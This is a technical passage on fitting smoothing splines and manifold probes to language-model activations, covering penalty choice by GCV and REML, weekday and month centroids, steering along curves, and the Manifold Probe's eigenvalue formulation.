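A function with dₖ = 0 counts fully, and one with a large λdₖ hardly counts. For example, six functions might have penalties 0, 0, 1, 16, 81 and 256. The constant and the straight line have zero penalty, and the other penalties grow as the fourth power of the frequency, as they do for waves.

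| Penalty dₖ | Share kept at λ = 0.1 | Share kept at λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.999 |
| 16 | 0.385 | 0.984 |
| 81 | 0.110 | 0.925 |
| 256 | 0.038 | 0.796 |
| Sum | 3.44 | 5.70 |

At λ = 0.1 the fit has about 3.44 effective degrees of freedom and is a little more flexible than a parabola, which has three. At λ = 0.001 it has about 5.70 and is close to the unpenalised fit, which has six. The effective degrees of freedom never fall below two, however large λ is.

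Eilers and Marx fitted a curve to 133 measurements of the acceleration of a dummy's head in simulated motorcycle crashes, using 20 intervals and therefore 23 B-splines. Raising λ ten-thousandfold, from 0.001 to 10, lowered the effective degrees of freedom only from 21.2 to 6.8. Cross-validation gave λ = 0.5, which corresponds to 11.7 effective degrees of freedom. Other researchers can interpret the effective degrees of freedom more readily than λ, which means little to them on its own.

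The effective degrees of freedom describe how freely one function of z can wiggle, which is different from the embedding dimension. A half circle has an embedding dimension of two, even if fitting each of its coordinates takes four or five effective degrees of freedom.

### Choosing λ from the data

The error on the training data can't guide the choice, because it is always lowest at λ = 0. Cross-validation leaves out some of the examples, fits the rest, and measures the error on those left out, for a range of values of λ. Leaving out one example at a time sounds expensive, but Craven and Wahba prove a shortcut. The error on the i-th example when the fit leaves it out equals

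(yᵢ − f(zᵢ))/(1 − Aᵢᵢ),

where f is the fit to all the data. A single fit therefore gives all n errors.

Generalised cross-validation (GCV) replaces each Aᵢᵢ with the average of them all, which is the effective degrees of freedom (edf) divided by n:

GCV(λ) = n Σ (yᵢ − f(zᵢ))² / (n − edf)².

The best λ minimises this score. With 100 examples, a fit with 5 degrees of freedom and a squared error of 50 scores 0.554. A fit with 10 degrees of freedom needs a squared error below 44.9 to score lower.

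Craven and Wahba show that, as n grows, the expected error at the λ that minimises the expected value of GCV approaches the lowest that any λ could give. They also tested minimising GCV itself on three curves with 50 points each, and the error was between 1.01 and 1.42 times the lowest possible. An older rule raises λ until the leftover scatter matches the known noise. It is easy to apply to centroids, whose standard errors are easy to estimate, but it smooths too much, and its error in the same tests was up to 2.38 times the lowest possible. Even a perfect fit absorbs some of the noise, so the leftover scatter should be a little smaller than the noise.

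In one run with very little noise, GCV chose no smoothing. This did little harm, with an error 1.12 times the lowest, but it points to a known weakness of GCV, which fairly often accepts flexibility that only fits noise. For large n, GCV accepts one more degree of freedom whenever it lowers the squared error by more than twice the noise variance. A degree of freedom that fits only noise lowers the squared error by one noise variance on average, and if the noise is normal, by more than twice that about 16% of the time.

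*Fast stable restricted maximum likelihood and marginal likelihood estimation of semiparametric generalized linear models* (Wood, 2011) illustrates the result with ten datasets drawn from the same true curve. GCV plotted against log λ has a very shallow minimum on the side of too little smoothing, so the chosen λ varies a lot between datasets. For data with no signal, where λ should be as large as possible, GCV sometimes had several minima, and minimizing it gave a wiggly curve.

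Wood prefers restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which treats the choice as a problem of estimating variances. It takes the weights of the penalised functions to be random draws from normal distributions with variance σ²/(λdₖ), where σ² is the noise variance. A large λ then means that wiggles are small. REML chooses the λ that makes the observed data most probable, averaged over all the curves which that λ allows. Up to a constant, it minimises

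[Σ (yᵢ − f(zᵢ))² + λβᵀSβ]/σ² + Σ log(1 + 1/(λdₖ)) + (n − M) log σ²,

where the middle sum covers the functions with dₖ above zero, and M is the number that escape the penalty (two for an ordinary spline and one for a periodic one). The middle sum is the price of flexibility. For the six functions in the table it rises from 3.0 at λ = 0.1 to 15.2 at λ = 0.001, and it has no upper limit as λ approaches zero. With more examples than basis functions and some noise in the data, REML can't choose zero smoothing.

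Wood compared the methods on simulated datasets of 400 points each, with 200 datasets for each of five kinds of noise, and several noise levels. REML had lower average error than GCV and similar criteria, mostly because a small share of the GCV fits were far too wiggly. Wood also cites a theoretical comparison by Reiss and Ogden (2009), *Smoothing parameter selection for a class of semiparametric linear models*, which found that GCV gave more variable values of λ and was more likely to have several minima.

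REML can be badly biased, according to Kou and Efron (2002), who call it generalised maximum likelihood and propose a compromise between it and a close relative of GCV. In theory, REML also smooths too little in very large samples, where GCV should have lower prediction error, but Wood's simulations with the least noise showed no sign of GCV catching up. REML still seems the better default for fits to activations, and Modell used it for both years and places. If GCV gives a visibly different curve, the data don't determine how much the curve should bend.

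Both criteria assume that the errors of different examples are independent, which is false for works by the same creator. When one Queen song is left out, the model is still fitted to the others, so a wiggle that follows Queen's songs through the 1970s and 1980s looks like a real feature of those years. The result is too little smoothing, and adding more songs by the same artists doesn't fix it. Cross-validation with grouped splits, which keep all of an artist's songs in the same fold, fixes the problem but requires refitting for each fold.

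None of these methods tests whether the network represents the concept at all. Wood added a second penalty that can shrink even a straight line to zero, and counted a variable as absent if its effective degrees of freedom were 0.2 or below. In simulations with six irrelevant variables, these variables were still kept 62% of the time with REML and 71% with GCV. A curve that isn't shrunk to zero may therefore still be noise, and only held-out data can rule that out.

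### Signs of too much or too little smoothing

An over-smoothed curve cuts across the bends in the data, so a fitted loop is too small or an arc too straight. If you average the residuals yᵢ − f(zᵢ) over each stretch of, say, five years, several averages in a row have the same sign and differ from zero by much more than their standard errors. The training and test scores are both low and close together, and both rise as λ falls. If the effective degrees of freedom are very near two, the fit is practically a straight line, which may be correct but is worth checking against a smaller λ.

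An under-smoothed curve has wiggles about as wide as a few knot intervals, often with a hook at one end. Its training score is well above its test score. The clearest test is to fit two halves of the data separately, keeping all works by one creator in the same half, and plot the two curves over each other. Bends that appear in both are probably real. Wiggles lengthen the curve, which inflates distances measured along it, and they distort its direction even more than its position. In Craven and Wahba's noisiest examples, with noise of about a tenth of the curve's average height, GCV recovered the curve well, but even the best estimate of its slope was "fairly crude".

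Sometimes both sets of signs appear in one fit, because a single λ applies to the whole range. In the motorcycle data, the head barely moves at first, then accelerates violently, then settles. Wood's fit with one λ was bumpy in the calm stretches because λ had to be small enough for the curve to follow the violent one. Letting the penalty vary smoothly along the range, with five smoothing parameters instead of one, removed the bumps and used fewer effective degrees of freedom. A concept whose curve turns sharply in one region and runs nearly straight in another also needs a varying penalty, or a rescaled z that spreads the bending more evenly.

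## Drawing a spline through average activations

The simplest way to fit a curve is to average the activations for each concept value and join the averages with a spline. Wurgaft and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1 8B for weekdays, months, letters and ages. They used simple addition problems as prompts, such as which month comes four months after January, and took the correct answer as the concept value.

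### From prompts to a curve

The fit takes five steps:

1. Run every prompt and save the activation at its last token, after layer 28.
2. Apply PCA to all the activations for one concept and keep 64 components.
3. Average the reduced activations of all prompts with the same answer. This gives one centroid cᵢ for each concept value.
4. Give each centroid an intrinsic coordinate uᵢ. For letters and ages this is the position in the sequence. For weekdays and months it is the centroid's angle in the plane of the first two components.
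5. In each of the 64 dimensions, draw the cubic spline in u that passes exactly through the centroids. Letters and ages get a natural spline, weekdays and months a periodic one.

The result is a function s(u) that gives a point for every u, including values between the centroids. It has a simple form:

s(u) = L₁(u)c₁ + … + L_m(u)c_m,

where m is the number of concept values and Lᵢ is the spline that equals 1 at uᵢ and 0 at every other centroid's coordinate. The functions Lᵢ depend only on the coordinates and the end conditions. Once these are fixed, the network affects the curve only through the m centroids.

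| Concept | Values | Prompts | Prompts per value | Spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 49 | 7 | periodic |
| Months | 12 | 84 | 7 | periodic |
| Letters, C to Z | 24 | 48 | 2 | natural |
| Ages, 10 to 100 | 91 | 909 | about 10 | natural |

For weekdays, the seven prompts behind each centroid include every starting day once and every increment once. If the activation still holds a trace of the starting day, that trace adds the same vector to all seven centroids (under the additive model) and doesn't change the curve's shape. Months lack this balance because their increments also stop at seven. The centroid for August averages over prompts that start from January through July, and the centroid for September averages over prompts that start from February through August. Any trace of the starting month therefore varies with the answer and becomes part of the fitted curve.

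In Python, SciPy's *CubicSpline* does step 5 in one call, but its default end condition is neither natural nor periodic, so the caller has to specify which to use. A periodic fit needs coordinates in increasing order, with the first centroid repeated at the end and its coordinate increased by one full period. Outside the range of the data, the function extends the nearest cubic piece, so even a natural spline doesn't continue as a straight line.

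The procedure also requires someone to supply the labels, their order and the choice between an open and a closed curve before fitting, as Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) point out in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*. Their alternative trains a small network to map activations into a space where distances match the differences between the model's output distributions. It needs no labels for individual prompts and no choice between an open and a closed curve, but someone still has to list the words that make up the concept. Steering with this method kept the model's outputs closer to natural ones than steering with the spline did for weekdays and months, but not for letters and ages.

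### Grids and cylinders

To fit surfaces, Wurgaft and colleagues used the random walks on a grid and a cylinder described earlier, each 2,048 nouns long. The concept value is the walk's current node, and its intrinsic coordinates are that node's position on the grid or cylinder. A thin-plate spline passes exactly through all 25 or 81 centroids with as little bending as possible. The surface for the flat grid is dome-shaped, which Wurgaft and colleagues attribute to the walk visiting inner nodes more often than those at the edge.

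Copying each centroid on the cylinder one period above and below turns 81 control points into 243 and gives points near the seam neighbours on both sides. The edges of the surface then meet at the centroids, but small gaps can remain elsewhere along the seam because the single copy on each side has no neighbours beyond it. Comparing the surface and its slope at an angle θ and at θ + 2π shows whether these gaps matter.

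### Seven points on a circle

An idealised week shows how much of the curve comes from the spline. Place seven centroids evenly on a circle of radius 1, so that neighbours are h = 2π/7 apart, or about 51.4°. The midpoint of the straight line between two neighbours has radius cos(h/2), about 0.901. For a periodic cubic spline with equal steps, the radius halfway between neighbours is

cos(h/2) × [1 + 3(1 − cos h)/(4(2 + cos h))],

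which is about 0.998. A cubic spline can't reproduce a circle exactly, as SciPy notes beside an example with four points, where the same formula gives 0.972. With seven points the difference is too small to see in a plot.

The straight line does much worse between points that are farther apart. Its midpoint has radius 0.623 for points two steps apart and only 0.223 for points three steps apart, such as Monday and Thursday. A straight path between distant days therefore passes close to the centre of the ring, far from any weekday's centroid.

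The spline is nearly a perfect circle because it is a smooth curve fitted to seven points, so its roundness is not evidence about what lies between them. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, which summarizes the Wurgaft study, describes the weekday activations as seven clusters to which the researchers fit a path. Gupta and colleagues argue that the stretches between the clusters have no meaning for the model, but settling this requires interventions.

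A simpler variant joins the centroids with straight segments. In one experiment with continuous concepts such as temperature and hue, Bhalla and colleagues divided the range into five to ten bins of equal width, averaged the activations in each bin and interpolated linearly between the averages. The segments cut inside the curve, and binning adds a second error because the average of points along an arc lies inside the arc. With seven bins around a circle of radius 1, the centroids lie at a radius of 0.967 and the midpoints of the segments at 0.871. Narrower bins reduce both errors but leave fewer examples in each average.

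### Equal steps or measured angles

Real centroids are less evenly spaced. In sentences that give a time and a weekday, Gupta and colleagues measured gaps of about 44° to 60° between neighbouring days. They still gave the days equally spaced values of u (0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on), whereas Wurgaft and colleagues used the centroids' angles.

Both curves pass through the same centroids, but they differ in between. Suppose the seven points lie on a unit circle, with one gap of 60° and six of 50°. A spline that uses the angles as coordinates has a radius of 0.995 in the middle of the wide gap. With equal steps, the radius drops to 0.967 there and rises to 1.016 in the middle of each gap beside it. The equal-step spline crosses every gap in the same interval of u, so it has to speed up for the wide one and slow down again, which distorts its path.

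With equal steps, the coordinate u measures time in days, and any unevenness in the network's spacing appears as a change of speed along the curve. With measured angles, the speed is nearly constant, but equal changes in u no longer correspond to equal times. Equal steps are therefore better for studying how the network spaces the days, and angles are better for drawing an accurate loop. For curves that don't lie roughly in one plane, one can replace the angles with the running total of straight-line distances between neighbouring centroids, measured in all dimensions.

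The order of the centroids is worth checking. Gupta and colleagues looked for the shortest closed tour through the seven centroids and confirmed that it visited them in calendar order. There are 360 possible tours, so this would rarely happen by chance.

### The full space or 64 components

Wurgaft and colleagues drew their splines after PCA, while Gupta and colleagues drew theirs in the full residual stream. For given coordinates, the curve is a weighted sum of the centroids, so projecting the centroids and then drawing the spline gives the same result as drawing the spline and then projecting it. PCA therefore changes the curve only by removing the parts of the centroids that lie outside the components it keeps.

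Using PCA to keep 64 components removes nothing for weekdays and letters, because the samples are so small. For months and ages it discards some dimensions, with the risks described earlier. PCA is more important here for defining the plane in which one measures the angles. It also limits an intervention to those 64 components, so the rest of the prompt's activation does not change.

The spline can't span more dimensions than its centroids do. The seven weekday centroids span at most six dimensions, and with any noise they span exactly six, even if the true curve is a flat ring. So the number of dimensions the weekday spline spans can't be used to estimate the embedding dimension.

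### Passing through every average

The splines for weekdays, months, letters and ages have no roughness penalty, and neither do the grid and the cylinder, so the fits reproduce any error in a centroid. For evenly spaced values, if noise moves one centroid by some distance, the curve moves by 60% of that distance halfway to each neighbour. In the next gap on either side, it moves by 13% of that distance in the opposite direction. The resulting bump, with a small dip on each side, can look like a real feature.

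Rare values cause most of the trouble. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so the centroid for a release year with 20 titles is five times noisier than one for a year with 500. An interpolating spline still passes exactly through both. Because it fits its own centroids perfectly by construction, a high R² on them is meaningless. A real test is to leave out one centroid and measure how far the curve through the others misses it, although this is harsh when there are only seven centroids.

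Noise also affects distances measured along the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second spline to the model's average output probabilities for each answer. They took square roots of the probabilities, which turns each distribution into a vector of length one, and kept the spline on the sphere of such vectors. For ages, distances along this spline had a correlation of 0.999 with distances along the activation curve, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distances between activations.

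This correlation is weaker evidence for a shared shape than it appears. Both curves pass through the ages in the same order. If neighbouring centroids are about equally far apart on each curve, the distance along either curve is roughly proportional to the difference in age, so the correlation is close to 1 whatever their shapes. Even random centroids would produce a correlation this high, because random points in many dimensions are all at similar distances from one another. Their straight-line distances would also correlate poorly with age, as in the reported result. The intervention experiments don't share this weakness.

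A smoothing spline avoids most of these problems. It minimises

Σ nᵢ‖cᵢ − s(uᵢ)‖² + λ∫‖s″(u)‖² du,

where nᵢ is the number of examples behind centroid i. For a given λ, this gives exactly the curve one would get by fitting all the individual activations, because the scatter of activations around their own centroid doesn't depend on s.

Wurgaft and colleagues used a smoothing spline in one case, a small network trained to predict the next video frame of a simulated car in a valley. They collected activations from 100 runs, divided the car's position into 100 bins and averaged the activations in each. They weighted each average by the square root of the number of examples in its bin. If this weight multiplies the error before squaring, each bin's influence on the fit is proportional to that number, as in the formula above. Exact interpolation is defensible for a handful of centroids from tightly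 controlled prompts. A smoothing penalty is the better default when examples are spread as unevenly across values as they are for release years.

### Averages where no activation lies

More data removes noise from a centroid, but it can't help if the activations for one concept value form two clusters. The centroid then lies between the clusters, where there may be no activations.

Gupta and colleagues used prompts that leave the day uncertain between two weekdays, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves," and recorded the activation at the full stop. For days two or three steps apart, the activations formed two clusters, each in the direction of one of the named days. They analysed the clusters separately because a single average over both would have looked like a representation of something in between. For neighbouring days, the clusters were too close to separate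 cleanly.

Neighbouring days are also where the mistake is easiest to make. On the idealised circle, the average of two neighbouring clusters has radius 0.901, close enough to the ring to be mistaken for a point on it. If the prompts gradually shift from one day to the other, the share p of activations in the second cluster grows from 0 to 1. The centroids then move smoothly from the first cluster to the second, and a spline through them looks continuous even though every activation is near one end or the other.

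The problem is visible in the individual activations. If the clusters are a distance D apart and a fraction p of the activations falls in one of them, the mixture adds a variance of D²p(1 − p) along the line that joins them. Scatter along the curve that is small at both ends and large in the middle is therefore a warning sign. A histogram of the activations along the line between the clusters will usually show whether there are two groups.

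Averaging can also merge several curves into one. Wurgaft and colleagues prompted the larger Llama 3.1 70B model with weekday sums that used increments of up to 20, and grouped the prompts by increment (1 to 5, 6 to 10 and so on). Each group had its own ring, and together the rings formed something like a curved cylinder. The model was less certain of its answers for larger increments. A single centroid per weekday averages across these rings, so the fitted curve depends partly on which increments the prompts contain.

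### The mean and spread of a list of numbers

There are only seven weekdays, so it is unclear what the curve between them should represent. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied quantities that have intermediate values. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers from 0 to 999, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model has a single token for each of these numbers, so its probabilities for the next number are easy to compare with the true distribution. After about 100 numbers, the two matched closely. The activation at the last comma, where the model predicts the next number, must therefore carry information about both μ and σ.

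Sarfati and colleagues first kept σ at 100 and varied μ from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, then kept μ at 500 and varied σ from 20 to 200. In a PCA plot, each set of activations lay along a smooth, strongly bent curve, and the two curves were roughly perpendicular. Activations from OLMo and LFM models formed similar shapes.

These curves describe lists whose distribution stays the same. When a list's mean jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the mean of the model's output adjusted quickly, but the output's spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to return to 100. The activations left the curve for σ = 100 and rejoined it at the other end. So activations may not follow even a well-fitted curve when the quantity changes.

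**Interpolated probes.** Sarfati and colleagues also trained a linear classifier at each layer to identify which of the nine means a list had. Its accuracy was 87% at the first layer and 99% at the last. The classifier has one weight vector for each mean, and these vectors changed gradually with μ. A vector interpolated between those for 300 and 400 resembled the one learned for 350. A probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 also worked on nearby pairs of means but did steadily worse on more distant pairs, as expected if the relevant direction rotates as μ changes.

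The probe weight vectors thus form a different curve from the feature manifold. The activations lie along the manifold, while the weight vectors give the directions that best separate one mean from the others. Sarfati and colleagues stress this difference, which is a reason not to treat a spline through the weight vectors as showing the shape of the representation.

The experiment compared two ways of steering the model's output from a mean of 300 to 500. The first added half the difference between the centroids for 700 and 300 to the last-layer activations. This moved the mean as intended but made the spread much too large. The second followed a spline through the centroids and kept the spread far closer to 100. The comparison favours the spline because 500 was one of the nine means, so the spline already passed through a centroid for it. Fitting the spline without that centroid would better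 test how well it works between centroids.

The straight line could have worked. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log-probability of a number y is −(y − μ)²/2σ², up to a constant. Averaging the log-probabilities for means of 300 and 700 gives those for a mean of 500 with the same σ, again up to a constant. Between the last layer and the log-probabilities, the model only rescales the activation and applies a linear map. If its outputs were exactly normal and the rescaling had no effect, the halfway point would therefore have had the right spread. The widening must come from the rescaling or from the outputs not being exactly normal, perhaps in the tails.

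Steering with the probe vectors showed a similar difference between straight and curved paths. Adding the difference between the vectors for 700 and 300 widened the output distribution again. Following a spline through a low-dimensional summary of the probe vectors, so that the steering direction changed along the path, kept the spread steady, but only for means between 300 and about 500.

**Two curves and a sheet.** Mean and spread together should trace out a surface. Sarfati and colleagues tried to build it from two one-dimensional splines, c_μ for the mean at σ = 100 and c_σ for the spread at μ = 500:

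c(μ, σ) ≈ c(500, 100) + [c_μ(μ) − c_μ(500)] + [c_σ(σ) − c_σ(100)].

This is correct by construction along the two original curves. Elsewhere, the predicted centroids clearly did not match those measured from lists with the corresponding mean and spread.

This may be because the log-probability of a normal distribution contains the term yμ/σ², so the effect of changing the mean depends on the spread. Raising the mean by 50 changes the output drastically when σ is 20 but only slightly when σ is 200, so a single shift in activation space is unlikely to work for both. A surface fit can capture this interaction, but it needs centroids across the whole grid. For nine means and five spreads, that is 45 combinations instead of the 13 on the two curves.

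The result is also evidence against the additive model of activations, at least for the mean and the spread, because the curve for the mean changes shape with the spread. A curve measured at one spread is therefore valid only for that spread.

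## Learning the curve and its read-out together

The splines in the previous section use the concept value to predict the average activation in every direction. A linear probe uses the activations to predict the concept value, and finds a single direction. Modell's Manifold Probe combines the two approaches. It finds the smooth functions of the concept value that the activations predict best, then regresses the activations on those functions. It works on individual activations, so examples don't need to share concept values. This suits release dates, which the data give as decimal years.

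### The objective

For release years, the probe looks for a function f of the year, a weight vector w and a constant b that minimise

Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f J(f).

The sum is the squared error of predicting f(z) from the activation, λ_w sets the ridge penalty on w, and λ_f is the smoothing parameter for f. Here f is a weighted sum of basis functions whose weights β are fitted together with w and b, whereas an ordinary linear probe fixes f(z) = z and fits only w and b.

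To rule out constants, f must again have mean zero and a fixed variance, here set to one. Each further f must also be uncorrelated with those already found, because otherwise the search would return the same function again. Modell calls the resulting functions, f₁, f₂ and so on, "features". In this section, a feature is thus a function of the concept value, not a feature of a sparse autoencoder.

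### Reducing it to an eigenvalue problem

For fixed penalties, the problem has an exact solution. Let H hold the basis functions evaluated at the training values and X the activations, one example per row, with the mean of every column subtracted. The values of f are then Hβ, and the roughness is βᵀSβ, as before.

1. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = −w·x̄, where x̄ is the mean activation. With centred data, b drops out and the objective becomes ‖Hβ − Xw‖² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f βᵀSβ.
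2. For any fixed β, finding w is a ridge regression with Hβ as its target, so w = (XᵀX + λ_w I)⁻¹XᵀHβ.
3. Write P = X(XᵀX + λ_w I)⁻¹Xᵀ for the matrix that turns a target into its ridge predictions, so that Xw = PHβ. Putting this w back into the objective, the squared error becomes βᵀHᵀ(I − 2P + P²)Hβ. Since P² equals P minus λ_w X(XᵀX + λ_w I)⁻²Xᵀ, the extra piece cancels the ridge penalty exactly. Error and ridge penalty together come to βᵀHᵀ(I − P)Hβ.
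4. What remains is to minimise βᵀMβ, with M = Hᵀ(I − P)H + λ_f S, while holding the variance of f at one. The variance is βᵀΣβ, where Σ now stands for the matrix HᵀH/n and not for a sum. A Lagrange multiplier ν for this constraint gives

Mβ = νΣβ.

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, which standard software solves directly, with no risk of stopping at a local minimum. Multiplying both sides by βᵀ shows that the objective at a solution equals ν, so the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue gives f₁, the next smallest gives f₂, and so on. The eigenvectors satisfy βⱼᵀΣβₖ = 0 for j ≠ k, so the features are uncorrelated, as required. The matrices have one row per basis function, which means a few hundred rows for release years.

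B-splines add up to a constant, so after centring, one weighted sum of the columns of H is zero and the weights are not unique. Removing this redundant combination first, for example with a singular value decomposition, makes the weights unique.

Since the squares of f(zᵢ) add up to n, the quantity 1 − ν/n is the training R² when both penalties are zero. With penalties, it is somewhat lower than the training R² because ν includes the penalties as well as the error.

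### From features to a curve

Each feature fₖ comes with weights wₖ that read it from an activation. To draw the curve one also needs the direction in which the activations move when fₖ changes. A regression of the activations on fₖ gives it:

uₖ = (1/n) Σ fₖ(zᵢ)(xᵢ − x̄) = XᵀHβₖ/n.

The fitted curve, measured from the mean activation, is

φ̂(z) = u₁f₁(z) + … + u_d f_d(z),

where d is the number of features kept. Because the features are uncorrelated, adding another one leaves the earlier directions unchanged.

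The vectors wₖ and uₖ usually point in different directions. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain why with an example of two measurement channels. The first contains a signal plus a disturbance, s + d, and the second contains only the disturbance, d. The best read-out subtracts the second channel from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But the signal appears only in the first channel, so its direction is (1, 0). A large weight can therefore fall on a channel that contains none of the signal. The same algebra applies to the entries of an activation. In the Manifold Probe, wₖ = n(XᵀX + λ_w I)⁻¹uₖ, so the weights are the direction corrected for correlations among the entries.

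The formula for uₖ also connects the method to the splines of the previous section. If one kept every feature that the basis allows, φ̂ would be the least-squares spline fitted to all the activations without a roughness penalty. The Manifold Probe instead keeps only those that a linear read-out can recover from single activations.

### A small example

A case with known answers shows what the probe returns. Let z be uniform with mean zero and variance one, so that it runs from −√3 to √3. Take the functions

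f₁(z) = z and f₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√0.8.

Both have mean zero and variance one (z² has variance 0.8), and they are uncorrelated. Let the activation have two entries,

x = (2f₁(z), f₂(z)) + (ε₁, ε₂),

where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent noise with variance one. The true curve is a parabola.

The first entry of x has variance 4 + 1 = 5 and a covariance of 2 with f₁, so the best weight for predicting f₁ is 2/5 = 0.4 and the R² is 2²/5 = 0.8. The second entry has variance 2 and a covariance of 1 with f₂, so the weight and the R² are both 0.5. For any function of z with unit variance, let a and c be its correlations with f₁ and f₂. Its R² is 0.8a² + 0.5c², which is largest for f₁. Among functions uncorrelated with f₁, it is largest for f₂, and for functions uncorrelated with both, it is zero. With plenty of data and weak penalties, the probe therefore returns f₁, then f₂, and then functions it cannot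 predict.

| Feature | Direction u | Weights w | R² | Average prediction at a given z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | (2, 0) | (0.4, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 f₁(z) |
| f₂ | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 f₂(z) |

The last column comes from multiplying out the read-outs. The prediction is 0.4(2f₁ + ε₁) = 0.8f₁ + 0.4ε₁ for f₁ and 0.5f₂ + 0.5ε₂ for f₂. On average, each prediction is the true value multiplied by that feature's R², which pulls it towards the mean. Least squares should do this, because the best guess is closer to the mean when the reading is noisier.

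The shrinkage matters when plotting individual activations beside the fitted curve. Modell maps each activation into the space of the curve with Ψ(x) = Σ uₖ(wₖ·x + bₖ). In the example, the fitted curve is 6.93 wide and 3.35 high, while the averages of Ψ(x) trace a curve 5.54 wide and 1.68 high. The cloud of points lies inside the fitted curve and looks straighter, even though the fit is perfect. Dividing each read-out by its R² moves the averages back onto the curve but also magnifies the noise.

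### The linear probe as a limiting case

A very large λ_f forces f to be a straight line. With mean zero and variance one, that line has to be z itself after standardisation, up to its sign. The weights then become

w = (XᵀX + λ_w I)⁻¹Xᵀz,

with z standing for the standardised training values. These are the weights of the ordinary ridge probe, so a linear probe is a Manifold Probe with very strong smoothing that stops after one feature.

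In the example above, f₁ is already a straight line, so smoothing changes nothing. Suppose instead that the parabola is the larger part, with x = (f₁, 2f₂) plus the same noise. With weak smoothing, the probe finds f₂ first, with an R² of 0.8, and z second, with an R² of 0.5. The roughness J of f₂ is about 17.3. Every function that is symmetric about zero and meets the constraints has a roughness of at least about 12.0, so its objective is at least 0.2n + 12.0λ_f. The straight line has an objective of 0.5n, because it incurs no penalty. Once λ_f exceeds about 0.025n, the straight line must come first. An ordinary probe would give the R² of 0.5 and miss the function that the activations represent more precisely.

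Strong smoothing can also make later features misleading. After the straight line, the next feature must have unit variance and no correlation with z, so it has to bend. If λ_f is very large, the search picks the smoothest function that meets these conditions, whether or not the activations predict it. That function looks much like a parabola, and plotting it against f₁ gives a neat arc even for random activations. A periodic basis contains no straight line, so the smoothest features are a sine and a cosine with one period, which always form a circle when plotted against each other. Such plots are informative about the activations only if the features have a clearly positive R² on held-out data.

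### Fitting by alternating regressions

The eigenvalue problem requires λ_w and λ_f in advance, and each feature may need its own pair. Cross-validation over a grid of both is possible. Modell prefers to alternate between two regressions, each with only one penalty to choose:

1. Hold f fixed and predict its values from the activations by ridge regression. This gives w.
2. Hold w fixed and smooth the predictions w·xᵢ as a function of zᵢ, using a roughness penalty λ̃_f and keeping the result uncorrelated with the earlier features.
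3. Rescale the result to variance one, call it f, and start again.

The idea of fitting such pairs by repeated least squares is old. *Robust Sparse Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2015) traces it to Wold in 1968.

Writing the two regressions as formulas shows where the procedure leads. For the first feature, one round replaces β by Tβ and rescales it, where

T = (HᵀH + λ̃_f S)⁻¹HᵀPH.

Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a vector by the same matrix and rescales the result. It converges to the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue if that eigenvalue is unique and the starting vector is not orthogonal to that eigenvector. The same argument applies to the later features within the space of functions uncorrelated with the earlier features.

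It remains to check that this eigenvector solves the original problem. Rearranging Mβ = νΣβ gives

HᵀPHβ = (1 − ν/n)HᵀHβ + λ_f Sβ.

If λ̃_f = λ_f/(1 − ν/n), the right-hand side equals (1 − ν/n)(HᵀH + λ̃_f S)β. Then Tβ = (1 − ν/n)β, so the largest eigenvalue of T corresponds to the smallest ν. λ̃_f differs from λ_f because the second regression smooths predictions that have already shrunk. In the first example, with weak penalties, λ̃_f would be 1.25 times λ_f for f₁ and twice λ_f for f₂. A value of λ_f taken from the alternating procedure therefore has to be converted to λ̃_f before it is used in the eigenvalue problem.

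The example also shows how fast the procedure works. Each round multiplies the f₁ part of a function by 0.8 and the f₂ part by 0.5, so the ratio of f₂ to f₁ shrinks to 0.625 of its previous value. If the two parts start out equal, the f₂ part is less than 1% as large as the f₁ part after ten rounds. With R² values of 0.80 and 0.75, this would take 72 rounds. If the R² values were equal, as for the sine and cosine of an evenly represented circle, the ratio would never change. The pair would still span the right plane, but the starting function would determine which wave the procedure found first.

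Both steps are ridge-type regressions, so GCV or REML can choose the penalty again each time. In the first step, the criterion measures how well the activations predict the current f, and in the second, it measures how much of the variation in w·x with z is smooth signal. X and H need to be decomposed only once. After that, trying another value of λ takes very little computation and does not involve the individual examples.

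Modell's convergence proof assumes that the penalties are fixed. If they change from round to round, T changes too, so the guarantee applies only once they have settled. It is sensible to freeze them then and run more rounds until f stops changing. GCV and REML also treat the target of each regression as fresh data, even though the other regression has just produced it from the same examples.

### Older relatives

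Statisticians have studied nearly the same problem for decades as canonical correlation analysis, and their results help in judging the new method. Canonical correlation analysis takes two sets of variables and finds a weighted sum of each so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. Here the two sets are the entries of the activation and the basis functions of z. For a function f with variance one, a smaller prediction error means a higher correlation, so without penalties the two methods solve the same problem.

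With thousands of variables, the correlations need penalties too. Tuzhilina, Tozzi and Hastie (2020), in *Canonical correlation analysis in high dimensions with structured regularization*, describe the standard version, which maximises

αᵀC_XY β / √[αᵀ(C_XX + λ₁I)α · βᵀ(C_YY + λ₂I)β],

where the matrices C hold the covariances within and between the two sets. Replacing the second I with the roughness matrix S gives the condition that the alternating regressions satisfy for f₁. Leurgans and co-authors had combined canonical correlation with a roughness penalty by 1993, as *Robust smoothed canonical correlation analysis for functional data* (2020) recounts.

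The methods differ after the first feature. In the penalised correlation problem, later solutions are orthogonal in a sense that includes the penalty, whereas the Manifold Probe makes the features themselves uncorrelated over the data, which keeps the formula for uₖ simple. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) notes that the values the correlation method maximises are no longer correlations once penalties are added. For the same reason, 1 − ν/n is a poor substitute for a test R².

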